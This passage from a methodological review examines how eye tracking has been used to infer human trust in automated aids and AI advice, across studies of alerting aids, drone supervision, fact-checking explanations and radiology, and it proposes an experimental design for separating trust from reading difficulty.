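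In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people do the tracking and monitoring tasks in three sessions, again with a 70% reliable aid. Over the sessions, performance-based trust rose and people looked at the monitoring task less. This happened both among participants who were told the aid was "automation" and among those who were told it was "autonomy". The other two kinds of trust did not rise.

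Practice or boredom could explain part of the fall in looking, as with drivers who get used to a car. The researchers suggest that repeated use helps people calibrate their trust to the aid's real capability. But a rise in trust improves calibration only if trust was too low to begin with, and people could greatly overtrust an aid whose warnings are wrong 30% of the time.

### How predictable the scanning is

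Counting looks ignores their order. Gaze transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict which panel a person will look at next from the one she is looking at now:

H = −Σ p(i) Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Here p(i) is the share of looks that go to panel i, and p(j|i) is the share of moves from panel i that lead to panel j. The stationary gaze entropy in the Leeds driving study depended only on how evenly people spread their fixations, not on the order of those fixations.

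Suppose two operators each give a third of their looks to tracking, a third to the gauges and a third to the radio. Operator A always looks from tracking to the gauges, then to the radio and back to tracking. Each look determines the next, so every p(j|i) that occurs is 1. H is therefore zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Operator B moves from each panel to the other two equally often. For each panel, the inner sum is 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = −1. Weighting each panel by a third and reversing the sign gives H = 1. A count of looks would show no difference between the two operators.

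Operators C and D in the table return to the tracking task after every look elsewhere, as someone might if they had to keep a circle inside a square.

| Operator | Tracking | Gauges | Radio | Where she looks next | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 33% | The next panel in a fixed round | 0 |
| B | 33% | 33% | 33% | Either of the other two, equally often | 1 |
| C | 50% | 25% | 25% | From tracking, the gauges or the radio equally often | 0.5 |
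| D | 50% | 10% | 40% | From tracking, the radio four times in five | 0.36 |

Researchers also have to decide whether consecutive fixations on the same panel count as a move. If they do, and operators A and B make four fixations each time they visit a panel, A's entropy rises from 0 to 0.81 and B's only from 1 to 1.06. The measure then depends largely on how long people stay on a panel, and shows little of the difference in how they move between panels.

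#### Trust and less predictable scanning

In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data that Sato and colleagues had collected with the Battery. People with higher performance-based trust scanned the screen less predictably. As with the count of looks, the researchers found no such relationship for process-based or purpose-based trust.

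This may be because a wary operator checks the gauges in a regular pattern, while a trusting one looks wherever other tasks require. If so, entropy could distinguish an operator who looks at the gauges out of suspicion from one who looks at them equally often out of habit.

But entropy also changes when the number of looks changes. If operator C came to trust the aid and looked around like operator D, her entropy would fall from 0.5 to 0.36, the opposite of what Yamani and colleagues found. Her entropy would instead rise if she started by looking mostly at the gauges and then divided her looks more evenly between the gauges and the radio. To find out what the order of looks adds, researchers would need to test whether entropy still predicts trust among people who look at the gauges equally often. The reanalysis also does not independently support the earlier result, because it uses data from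 the same research programme.

Workload is a more serious problem for transition entropy than for the count of looks. Cui and colleagues found that entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19 when the tracking task was harder, although the aid was just as reliable. Harder tracking had also lowered trust in the earlier experiments that Sato describes. Workload alone could therefore make trust and entropy rise and fall together, since someone who finds tracking easy has time both to look around and to notice when the aid is right.

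More frequent interruptions raised transition entropy, the opposite of the effect of load. Entropy was 0.22 in people who received 16 radio messages per trial and 0.19 in those who received 4. Cui and colleagues think that people who expected more messages checked the radio panel in advance. They doubt that the messages themselves made the difference, because the 12 extra ones lasted only 30 seconds each. But the extra messages took up 6 of the 20 minutes in total, so people's responses to them could have affected the average.

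### What people expect and what they experience

An operator's trust in an aid depends on what she has heard about it and how it performs. In *Eye Tracking*, Lu and Sarter (2019) examined together how trust varies with system reliability and with priming, which means shaping people's expectations before they use a system, for instance by telling them that it is excellent. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) write in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* that Lu and Sarter proposed inferring trust in real time from measures such as fixation duration and the length of the path the eyes travel.

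Studying both reliability and priming is useful because an aid's errors, like a car's poor driving, can attract looks regardless of trust. Priming leaves the aid's behaviour unchanged, so a measure that responds to reliability but not to priming may be detecting errors rather than trust.

Another way to separate trust from other influences is to give each person several aids at once. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both low and high workload. If a person looks more at one display than another during the same period, their personality, sleepiness and general workload cannot explain the difference. The number of errors on each display still can, because a 70% reliable display makes six times as many errors as a 95% reliable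 one.

#### When an aid almost never fails

Real alerting aids are often much more reliable than the one in the Battery experiments, which makes trust harder to measure. An operator who receives 40 warnings has about a 13% chance of seeing no false alarms if each warning is 95% likely to be right, and about a 67% chance if each is 99% likely to be right. Two people who use the same aid for the same time can therefore have quite different experiences of it.

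Gaze is also less informative about calibration when an aid is nearly perfect, because even a well-calibrated operator seldom needs to check the raw data. A researcher may not be able to tell that operator from an overtrusting one until the aid fails, and with one failure per session, each person has only one chance to notice it.

Sibley, Devlin, Foroughi and colleagues (2021) studied performance, trust and visual attention under these conditions in *Near-Perfect Automation*. They conclude that systems should be designed for the individual operator. They also recommend collecting several measures from each operator in real time, so that the system can adapt its help to the operator's state.

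### Predicting trust from gaze

A system that adapts to its operator needs to estimate the operator's trust at each moment. Several research groups have trained machine-learning models to do this from eye-tracking data.

#### Searching for survivors with drones

In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024), participants directed four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The system recommended flight paths, and every three minutes its advice switched between good and poor without notice. Poor recommendations sent drones outside the search area or through no-fly zones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 about once or twice a minute during four 12-minute missions.

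The researchers recruited 31 people and analysed data from 22, excluding three who had not followed the instructions and six whose trust ratings varied too little. For each remaining rating, they mapped where the person had looked in the previous 30 seconds. They then split each person's ratings into low and high trust at that person's median and trained a separate model for each person.

The best model was right 76% of the time. It identified all the low-trust moments, and 76% of the moments it labelled low trust were low trust. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that gaze can identify trust reliably. But a program that ignored the eye tracker and always output "low trust" would produce the same three figures, because about 76% of the ratings counted as low.

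Some of the other models distinguished slightly between high and low trust. One combined gaze with a measure based on pupil size and was right 72% of the time. Its published figures imply that it recognized roughly 18% of the high-trust moments and mislabelled 11% of the low-trust moments as high. This is only slightly better than guessing, even though the model had been trained on data from the same person. A single model for everyone did not perform well either.

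The gaze maps also seem to contradict Yamani and colleagues' findings. Gibbs and colleagues report that people looked around more consistently when they trusted the system than when they didn't. Kohn and colleagues had already noted inconsistent results for the location and pattern of eye movements.

The difference between the tasks may explain this. In the Battery, the raw data are in one panel, so a suspicious operator can keep looking back at the same place, whereas an operator checking a drone's route has to look across a whole map. Distrust could therefore make scanning more regular in the Battery and more scattered in the drone task. The drone study also had about three times as many low-trust maps as high-trust ones, and the larger set may vary more simply because it is larger.

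#### Cooking with an automated partner

In *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, Ries, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) found the more familiar pattern, in which less looking was associated with higher trust. People played Overcooked AI, a fast cooking game, with automated partners that were clumsy, rigid or adaptive. The pattern held for all three kinds of partner. People trusted the adaptive partner more and collided with it less.

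People also looked back at the partner more often in the game's complex kitchens and less often when the partner was more versatile. A player has to watch a clumsy partner to avoid bumping into it, whatever she thinks of its general abilities, so some of this looking may reflect the need to steer rather than her level of trust.

*Eyes on the Game* (2024) uses the same game to compare how well gaze and players' actions predict their skill, trust and intentions. Each was more useful in some situations, and a model that combined them consistently did best. Summarizing the gaze data first, as earlier research had done, could make predictions substantially worse. This supports the idea behind transition entropy, that totals discard useful information. It also suggests that a system that already records people's actions should not estimate their trust from gaze alone.

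#### Judging alarms

Wang and colleagues tried to predict trust calibration rather than trust. Ten people watched moving targets on a map and accepted or rejected an aid's alerts. They did 30 tasks at each of four reliability levels, from 50% to 90%, and knew the level in advance. They rated their trust after every six tasks. The researchers estimated trust between ratings with a formula that raised the estimate after each success of the aid and lowered it after each failure.

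They then put trust and reliability on scales from 0 to 100 and compared them. A person was called calibrated if their trust score was within 5% of the reliability score, undertrusting if it was lower, and overtrusting if it was higher. The rule is convenient, but a trust score of 70 on a questionnaire does not mean that a person expects the aid to be right 70% of the time.

The first stage of the model used gaze data and correctly identified 88% of the cases of undertrust but only 51% of the cases of overtrust, the more dangerous error. It misclassified most of the rest as calibrated trust. The second stage estimated the trust score for the cases labelled as calibrated and explained 90% of its variation.

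That second figure is weak evidence about gaze, because the researchers also used the aid's reliability as an input at this stage. By their definition, a calibrated person's trust score is within 5% of the reliability score. If all the cases had really been calibrated and spread evenly over the four levels, reliability alone would have explained about 98% of the variation in trust scores. The model should be compared with one that uses reliability but no eye-tracking data.

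### Why a model needs testing on new people

Wang and colleagues trained their model on four-fifths of their data and tested it on the rest. If they divided the recordings at random, the model may have scored well partly by identifying individual participants. Gonçalves and colleagues' study of takeovers has the same risk.

Suppose ten people each provide 100 recordings, and five of them always report high trust while the other five always report low trust. They also differ in pupil size, blinking and how far they open their eyes. A model can learn to identify each person from these differences and link that person to a level of trust. Its predictions will then be right for almost all test recordings from these ten people, even if gaze has nothing to do with trust, but no better than chance for an eleventh person.

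To prevent this, researchers can train the model on nine people, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each person has been the test case once. They must also choose the gaze measures and settings without using the test person's data, or information about that person will still leak into the model.

This kind of test also shows how little data there is. In the example, a thousand recordings contain only ten independent cases of high or low trust. Guessing would classify at least eight of ten new people correctly about 5% of the time, so a model's score of eight out of ten would be weaker evidence than it looks.

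A model for one person avoids the problem of recognizing people, but it has to work at a later time. Trust ratings given a minute apart are often similar, and so is gaze, since the screen has hardly changed. Testing on moments between the training moments is therefore too easy. In the drone study, researchers could train each person's model on the first three missions and test it on the fourth. They should compare its accuracy with two baselines: always giving the person's most common answer, and a model that uses only the quality of the system's recent advice.

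## Measuring trust in AI advice from attention to recommendations and explanations

An alerting aid only signals that something may be wrong, whereas many newer AI systems recommend a decision and explain it. For example, a person judging whether a news claim is true may see the AI's verdict, a paragraph of reasons and the documents they are based on before making her own decision.

A driver who trusts her car can watch a video instead of the road, but a fact-checker has to read something before she can decide. The fact-checker's total time looking at the screen therefore shows little about her trust, though how she divides that time between the parts of the screen may show more.

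The documents are the closest equivalent of the road or the gauges, so looking at them resembles checking. Looking at the explanation is much harder to interpret. A user may read it because she doubts the verdict, is interested in the subject, finds the text hard to follow or is willing to be guided by it. People who trust the AI less should read explanations for longer if doubt is the reason, but for less time if the reason is willingness to be guided.

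Eye tracking rests on the assumption that people actively process what they fixate, according to *Eye-Based Recognition of User Traits and States* (2025), a review of 90 studies. Even if this assumption holds, a fixation on an explanation shows only that someone is processing it, not why. *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* describes fixations on parts of an interface as a possible sign of how well users understand it, so someone could also look at an explanation for a long time because the layout is confusing.

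### Two readers who spend eight seconds on the explanation

Maya and Ruth are checking the same claim. Each reads the documents for 5 seconds, the AI's verdict for 2 and the explanation for 8. Ruth then accepts the verdict at once. Maya goes back to the documents for another 10 seconds before she decides.

| | Maya | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the explanation | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Explanation's share of looking time | 32% | 53% |
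| Time on the documents | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Returns to the documents after the explanation | 1 | 0 |

Dwell time on the explanation does not distinguish Maya from Ruth. The explanation took up a larger share of Ruth's looking time, but only because she stopped looking sooner. The order in which they looked at things is more informative, because only Maya had the chance to compare the explanation with the documents.

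The order in which people look at things can also mislead researchers. If the explanation mentions a sentence in the second document, Maya may have gone back because the explanation directed her there. Ruth may have reached her verdict from the documents before she saw that the AI agreed, in which case she didn't need to trust it. Researchers can check for this by asking participants for a first answer before showing them the advice.

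| First answer | After reading the explanation | Final answer | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the AI's | Decides at once | The AI's | Let the AI guide her |
| Differs from the AI's | Returns to the documents | The AI's | Checked, and found support for the AI |
| Differs from the AI's | Returns to the documents | Her own | Checked, and still disagreed |
| Same as the AI's | Decides at once | Unchanged | Little evidence about trust |

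The researcher also has to know whether the advice was correct. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI. Under the definition they use, appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Ruth's quick acceptance saves time if the verdict is right but is overreliance if it is wrong, and her eye movements are the same either way.

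### What people say they use

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found in *Show me the evidence* that explanations and evidence can be related to trust in opposite ways. In their fact-checking experiment, which did not use eye tracking, 208 people each assessed eight claims with the help of a language model. Everyone saw the model's verdict and certainty, and could click to open two documents. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the certainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

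For each claim, people chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, then marked the information they had used to decide. At the end, they answered ten questions about their trust in the system. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the correlations and the number of people.

| What people did more or less often | Correlation with stated trust | 95% confidence interval |
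|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction | +0.425 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| Used the explanation | +0.26 | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Used the evidence | −0.29 | −0.41 to −0.16 |

The result for evidence fits the idea that people check more when they trust less, but the result for explanations suggests that people who use them are more often being guided than doubting the advice. A researcher who counted the time spent on both as "checking" could miss a link with trust, because the opposite relationships might cancel out.

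Both correlations are modest, with trust accounting for about 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% for evidence. They are also based on what people reported using, which may differ from what they looked at. Someone who read an explanation closely and rejected it might not report using it, but an eye tracker would record a long look. People rated their trust last, so their trust may have been a result of agreeing with the AI as well as a cause.

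The paper's overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI is inconsistent with its correlations within each group, which are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups hardly differed in average trust or in how often they followed the AI, so combining them could not turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. The three average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and using evidence, so the paper may have given the within-group correlations for evidence by mistake.

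#### Explanations can replace checking without raising trust

The record of which documents people opened doesn't depend on their memory. People without real explanations were more likely to open every document (83%) than people in the two groups with explanations (55% and 57%). Average trust was 32 to 34 on a scale from 10 to 50 and did not differ significantly between the groups. People with explanations probably opened fewer documents because the explanations summarized them. An eye tracker would have recorded them looking less at the evidence, which a researcher could have mistaken for higher trust.

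In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to study nurses and shift planners working with a program that suggested changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off when the ward would be overstaffed. Here too, people generally liked the short explanations beside the suggestions, but the explanations did not significantly affect how much of the advice they accepted. The explanations also did not significantly affect how confident people felt.

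The researchers also studied trust, but gaze alone would be weak evidence of it in such a program. An explanation gives people more to read next to the advice, so they may look there longer whatever they think of the AI. Participants also had to think aloud while wearing the eye-tracking glasses, which may have changed where they looked, since people tend to look at what they are talking about.

#### When people can ignore the AI

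Warren and colleagues changed their task after piloting it with a few volunteers. At first, people had to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. Several ignored the AI and concentrated on the documents, which were enough to settle the question. The researchers then asked people whether they would use the AI's prediction, and gave them five minutes per claim. With the original task, long looks at the documents would mostly have reflected how people check facts, whatever they thought of the AI.

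### Looking at the recommendation itself

Cao and Huang (2022), in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, expected people who trusted an AI more to spend more time looking at its suggestion, because earlier research showed that people look longer at the option they end up choosing. The usual assumption about monitoring is the opposite, that people look less at a system they trust more.

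Participants saw a picture of a structure made of coloured blocks and worked out how it would look from above or below. The AI's answer appeared beside theirs after they had filled in four squares, by which time they had begun to form their own opinion. After each of ten problems, they rated how much they had relied on the AI and how much they had trusted it. The analysis covered 347 problems from 35 people.

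| Correlation with the share of time spent looking at the suggestion | View from above | View from below |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the final answer and the AI's | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Stated reliance | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Stated trust | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Cao and Huang call the correlations with agreement and stated reliance strong, but a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The correlations with trust were not significant. Each person also contributed about five problems to each column, so the results are less certain than they would be if each problem came from a different person.

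In the experiment, some participants had an AI that was always right, and others had one that got about half of the squares wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated its trust at 6.2 on average and the second at 2.3, yet the share of time spent looking at the suggestion did not differ significantly between them. A moderate difference could easily go undetected with groups of 14 and 11 people, but the result does not support using this share of time to measure trust.

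Participants' own accounts suggest a reason. Of the 24 who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 wrote that they had solved the problem themselves and then compared answers. Someone who does this has to look at the AI's suggestion whether or not she expects it to be right. She may look at a good AI's suggestion to confirm her answer and at a poor one's to find usable parts, and both add to dwell time.

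### Wrong advice and costly errors

People may also look longer at the evidence because a particular piece of advice seems wrong, even if they generally trust the system. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, had 54 people judge 12 factual claims, each with supporting text. Four claims came with correct AI advice, four with incorrect advice and four with none. For each claim, the researchers prepared correct and incorrect advice of matching length and format, so a longer look was not simply due to a longer text.

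| | No advice | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 77% | 82% |

People made fewer fixations on the claim and its supporting text with correct advice than with no advice. They made more fixations with incorrect advice than with correct advice, and they usually noticed whether the advice was right. The extra looking fits the idea that people check advice they doubt, but people also need effort to resolve a contradiction between two texts, even if they have no opinion of the AI.

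The researchers measured only people's general tendency to trust technology, before the task. They did not ask how much people trusted this AI, so any conclusion about that trust would have to be inferred from gaze. The advice may also not have mattered much, since correct advice did not make people more accurate. People may have been able to judge most claims from the text alone, as in Warren and colleagues' first version of the task.

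Sun, Wei and colleagues also trained models to predict from eye movements whether a decision would be correct. Most reached about 79% accuracy when trained on all the claims together, which the researchers consider fairly reliable. But people's decisions were correct about 79% of the time, so a program that predicted that every decision would be correct would be about as accurate without any eye-tracking data.

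The stakes of a task can also change how people check AI advice. *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025) describes an eye-tracking experiment on how the consequences of an error affect trust in AI. The 35 participants did a task with AI assistance. The question matters in medicine, for example, where the same system might help to choose a follow-up date or a drug dose.

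As with drivers at higher speeds, a person may check the advice on the dose more carefully when the consequences are more serious without trusting the AI less, so researchers need a trust rating at each level of consequences. With 35 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation if each person works at two levels, but the difference has to be about twice as large for the same chance if half of them work at each level.

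### Reading AI-written answers and code

People reading a chatbot's answer often have no evidence on the screen to check it against. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, asked 40 people in a laboratory to read answers to health questions and rate how much they trusted them. Health professionals wrote some of the answers, and a language model wrote the rest. Each answer was labeled as coming from a human professional or an AI, and some of the labels were false.

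People trusted the language model's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted answers with a human label more than answers with an AI label. Eye movements and pupil size varied with both the true source and the label. The differences between sources are hard to interpret because a language model and a doctor may write texts of different length and style. Changing only the label is a better test of whether trust affects reading, because the text stays the same.

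The researchers combined the eye data with heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature, and predicted whether a trust rating was high or low with 73% accuracy. The ratings measured trust, so the researchers did not have to infer it, but the accuracy figure does not show how much the eye data contributed. It also does not show that people who looked at an answer for a long time were checking it, since they had nothing to compare it with.

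Search engines mix the two situations by placing an AI-written answer above links to other pages. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded how people looked at such pages and measured their engagement with a questionnaire. Someone can find an answer absorbing and still doubt it, so engagement scores don't measure trust. The answer's position also affects where people look, since those who read from the top of the page will see it first whether or not they prefer it to the links.

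Programmers can check AI-written code by running it as well as by reading it. One programmer may glance at a function and run ten tests, while another reads every line and runs none. Judged by gaze alone, the first would seem to trust the AI more, even though she may have checked its work more thoroughly. Researchers should therefore record test runs and edits along with eye movements. There is little research to build on. *Eye-Based Recognition of User Traits and States* covers 90 studies that used machine learning to recognize people's states or traits from eye data, and only two of them had coding tasks.

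### Radiologists and AI marks on images

In radiology, an AI's recommendation can be a mark on the X-ray, so a radiologist who looks at the marked spot is looking at the advice and checking it at the same time. Her gaze on the rest of the image is more useful for studying reliance, because she has to search there herself to find anything the AI has missed.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read breast X-rays from 150 women with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. Half of the women had cancer.

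| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to separate cancer from non-cancer (AUC, where 1 is perfect) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Time fixating the region of the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |

The difference in reading time could be due to chance, but the other three differences were significant. Gommers and colleagues conclude that the AI made the search more efficient. They measured performance and gaze, so we would have to infer any conclusion about trust from the drop in coverage. Radiologists may have searched less because they trusted the AI to find everything, or because they had found the cancer and had no reason to keep looking.

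AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers also see a possible risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. In one case shown in the article, a radiologist read a healthy woman's images with and without the AI, and correctly decided not to call her back both times. The radiologist's coverage was 12.3% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Nobody can tell from such a case whether the reduced search was efficient or careless. Images in which the AI has missed a cancer would be a better test, because a radiologist who relies on the AI too much should search them less and miss more cancers.

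#### The opposite pattern in chest X-rays

In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists searched more of the image with AI marks than without. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected tumours, and again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate an AI that finds 80% of tumours and correctly leaves 80% of healthy images unmarked, and they told the radiologists these figures.

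On images with a correctly marked tumour, the boxes led the radiologists to it 1.3 seconds sooner. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. They may have kept looking because they knew the system missed one tumour in five. This is a simpler explanation than distrust of the boxes, which the result would suggest if less searching means more trust. They may also have been slower because everyone did the session with boxes first, when the task was still new. The two studies calculated coverage differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

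Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that the three radiologists relied on the boxes to different degrees. They base this on how often each radiologist followed the boxes and on the radiologists' gaze, but they did not measure trust. The last row of the table comes from 12 healthy images on which the researchers had drawn a misleading box. The times and coverage are medians for images with a correctly marked tumour.

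| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 71% | 95% | 77% |
| Reading time with boxes (without) | 14.6 (10.2) seconds | 5.2 (4.4) seconds | 13.2 (8.6) seconds |
| Share of the lungs covered with boxes (without) | 86% (68%) | 53% (47%) | 74% (62%) |
| Correct on misleading images with boxes (without) | 11 (12) | 2 (7) | 10 (12) |

Radiologist 2 made ten errors on the 12 misleading images, which supports a reading of overreliance. The radiologist's quick reading and narrow search are weaker evidence, because this radiologist was also the fastest and searched the least without any boxes. Comparing the three radiologists would therefore treat a personal habit as a sign of trust. A comparison with Radiologist 2's own baseline would suggest less reliance, since all three searched more when the boxes were present. Only the decisions show how often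 the boxes misled this radiologist.

### A procedure for studying attention to explanations

#### Define the regions

The researcher should define separate regions for the recommendation, the explanation, each document and the decision buttons. If the explanation mentions a passage, that passage should have its own region, so that she can tell a reader who follows the reference from one who searches the rest of the document.

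As on a dashboard, the gaps between regions have to allow for the tracker's error. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, an error of half a degree is about 5 millimetres, roughly the distance between two lines of ordinary print, so a tracker can show which paragraph someone is reading but often not which line.

The regions should stay in the same places throughout the session. Half the participants should have the explanation on the left and the documents on the right, and the other half the reverse, so that reading direction does not favour either. Researchers can also keep each document closed until the person clicks on it, as Warren and colleagues did. The clicks provide a second record of checking, even when the tracker loses track of the eyes, but the extra step may discourage some people from looking.

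#### Correct for text length and reading speed

Eight seconds can be a full reading for one person and a partial one for another. Before the main task, each participant should read a few neutral texts of similar difficulty, so that the researcher can calculate her usual speed. Then

relative reading time = time on the explanation × words per second / number of words

Suppose Maya and Ruth each spend 8 seconds on a 40-word explanation. Maya reads 5 words a second, so her relative reading time is 8 × 5/40 = 1, which is enough to read it once. Ruth reads 3 words a second, so hers is 0.6, and she probably skipped part of it. Without the correction for reading speed, they would seem to have given the explanation equal attention.

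The researcher should apply the formula to the first visit and count later visits separately. The first visit depends mainly on the length and difficulty of the text, whereas a person who comes back has already had a chance to read it. She should also report how many people never looked at the explanation, because an average may not show that a few people read it carefully while many skipped it.

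Dividing the time people spend looking at an explanation by its word count does not correct for difficult words or long sentences. It is better to write explanations of equal length and difficulty, and to use each text in every condition, with different people seeing it in each.

#### Change trust while the text stays the same

To show that attention to explanations tracks trust, researchers have to change people's trust without changing what they read. In one possible experiment, each participant works with two assistants, Blue and Green. During practice, participants learn the correct answer after each claim, and Blue is right 19 times out of 20 and Green 13 times.

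In the main part, Blue and Green are two names for the same system. Half of the participants see a given claim, recommendation and explanation under the name Blue, and the other half see them under the name Green. Each assistant gives the same number of wrong recommendations, and participants no longer learn the correct answers. They answer each claim before and after seeing the recommendation, and rate their trust in each assistant every few claims. The researchers explain the deception afterwards.

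Each person reads advice from both assistants, Green and Blue, and each text appears under both names, so reading speed, text length and text difficulty cannot explain a difference in attention between the assistants. With about 50 people, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The main part of the experiment should be short because people will gradually notice that Green is no worse than Blue.

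The researchers should also make half of the explanations harder to read, without changing their content or word count. If people spend longer on the hard explanations but trust both kinds equally, reading time partly measures difficulty. If they also go back to the documents more often for Green than for Blue, whether the explanation was easy or hard to read, the number of returns may be a better measure of trust than reading time.

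Researchers have to choose the main measure and predict whether it will rise or fall with trust before they see the data. Otherwise they could interpret longer reading as doubt if it goes with low trust, and as willingness to be guided if it goes with high trust. They should also analyze each person's results separately, because some people may read explanations more closely when they doubt the AI and others when they trust it.

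Finally, researchers should test whether gaze predicts new participants' trust ratings better than simpler records do. A program can already record whether a person changed her answer, how long she took and which documents she opened. An eye tracker is worth adding only if it improves on predictions made from these records.
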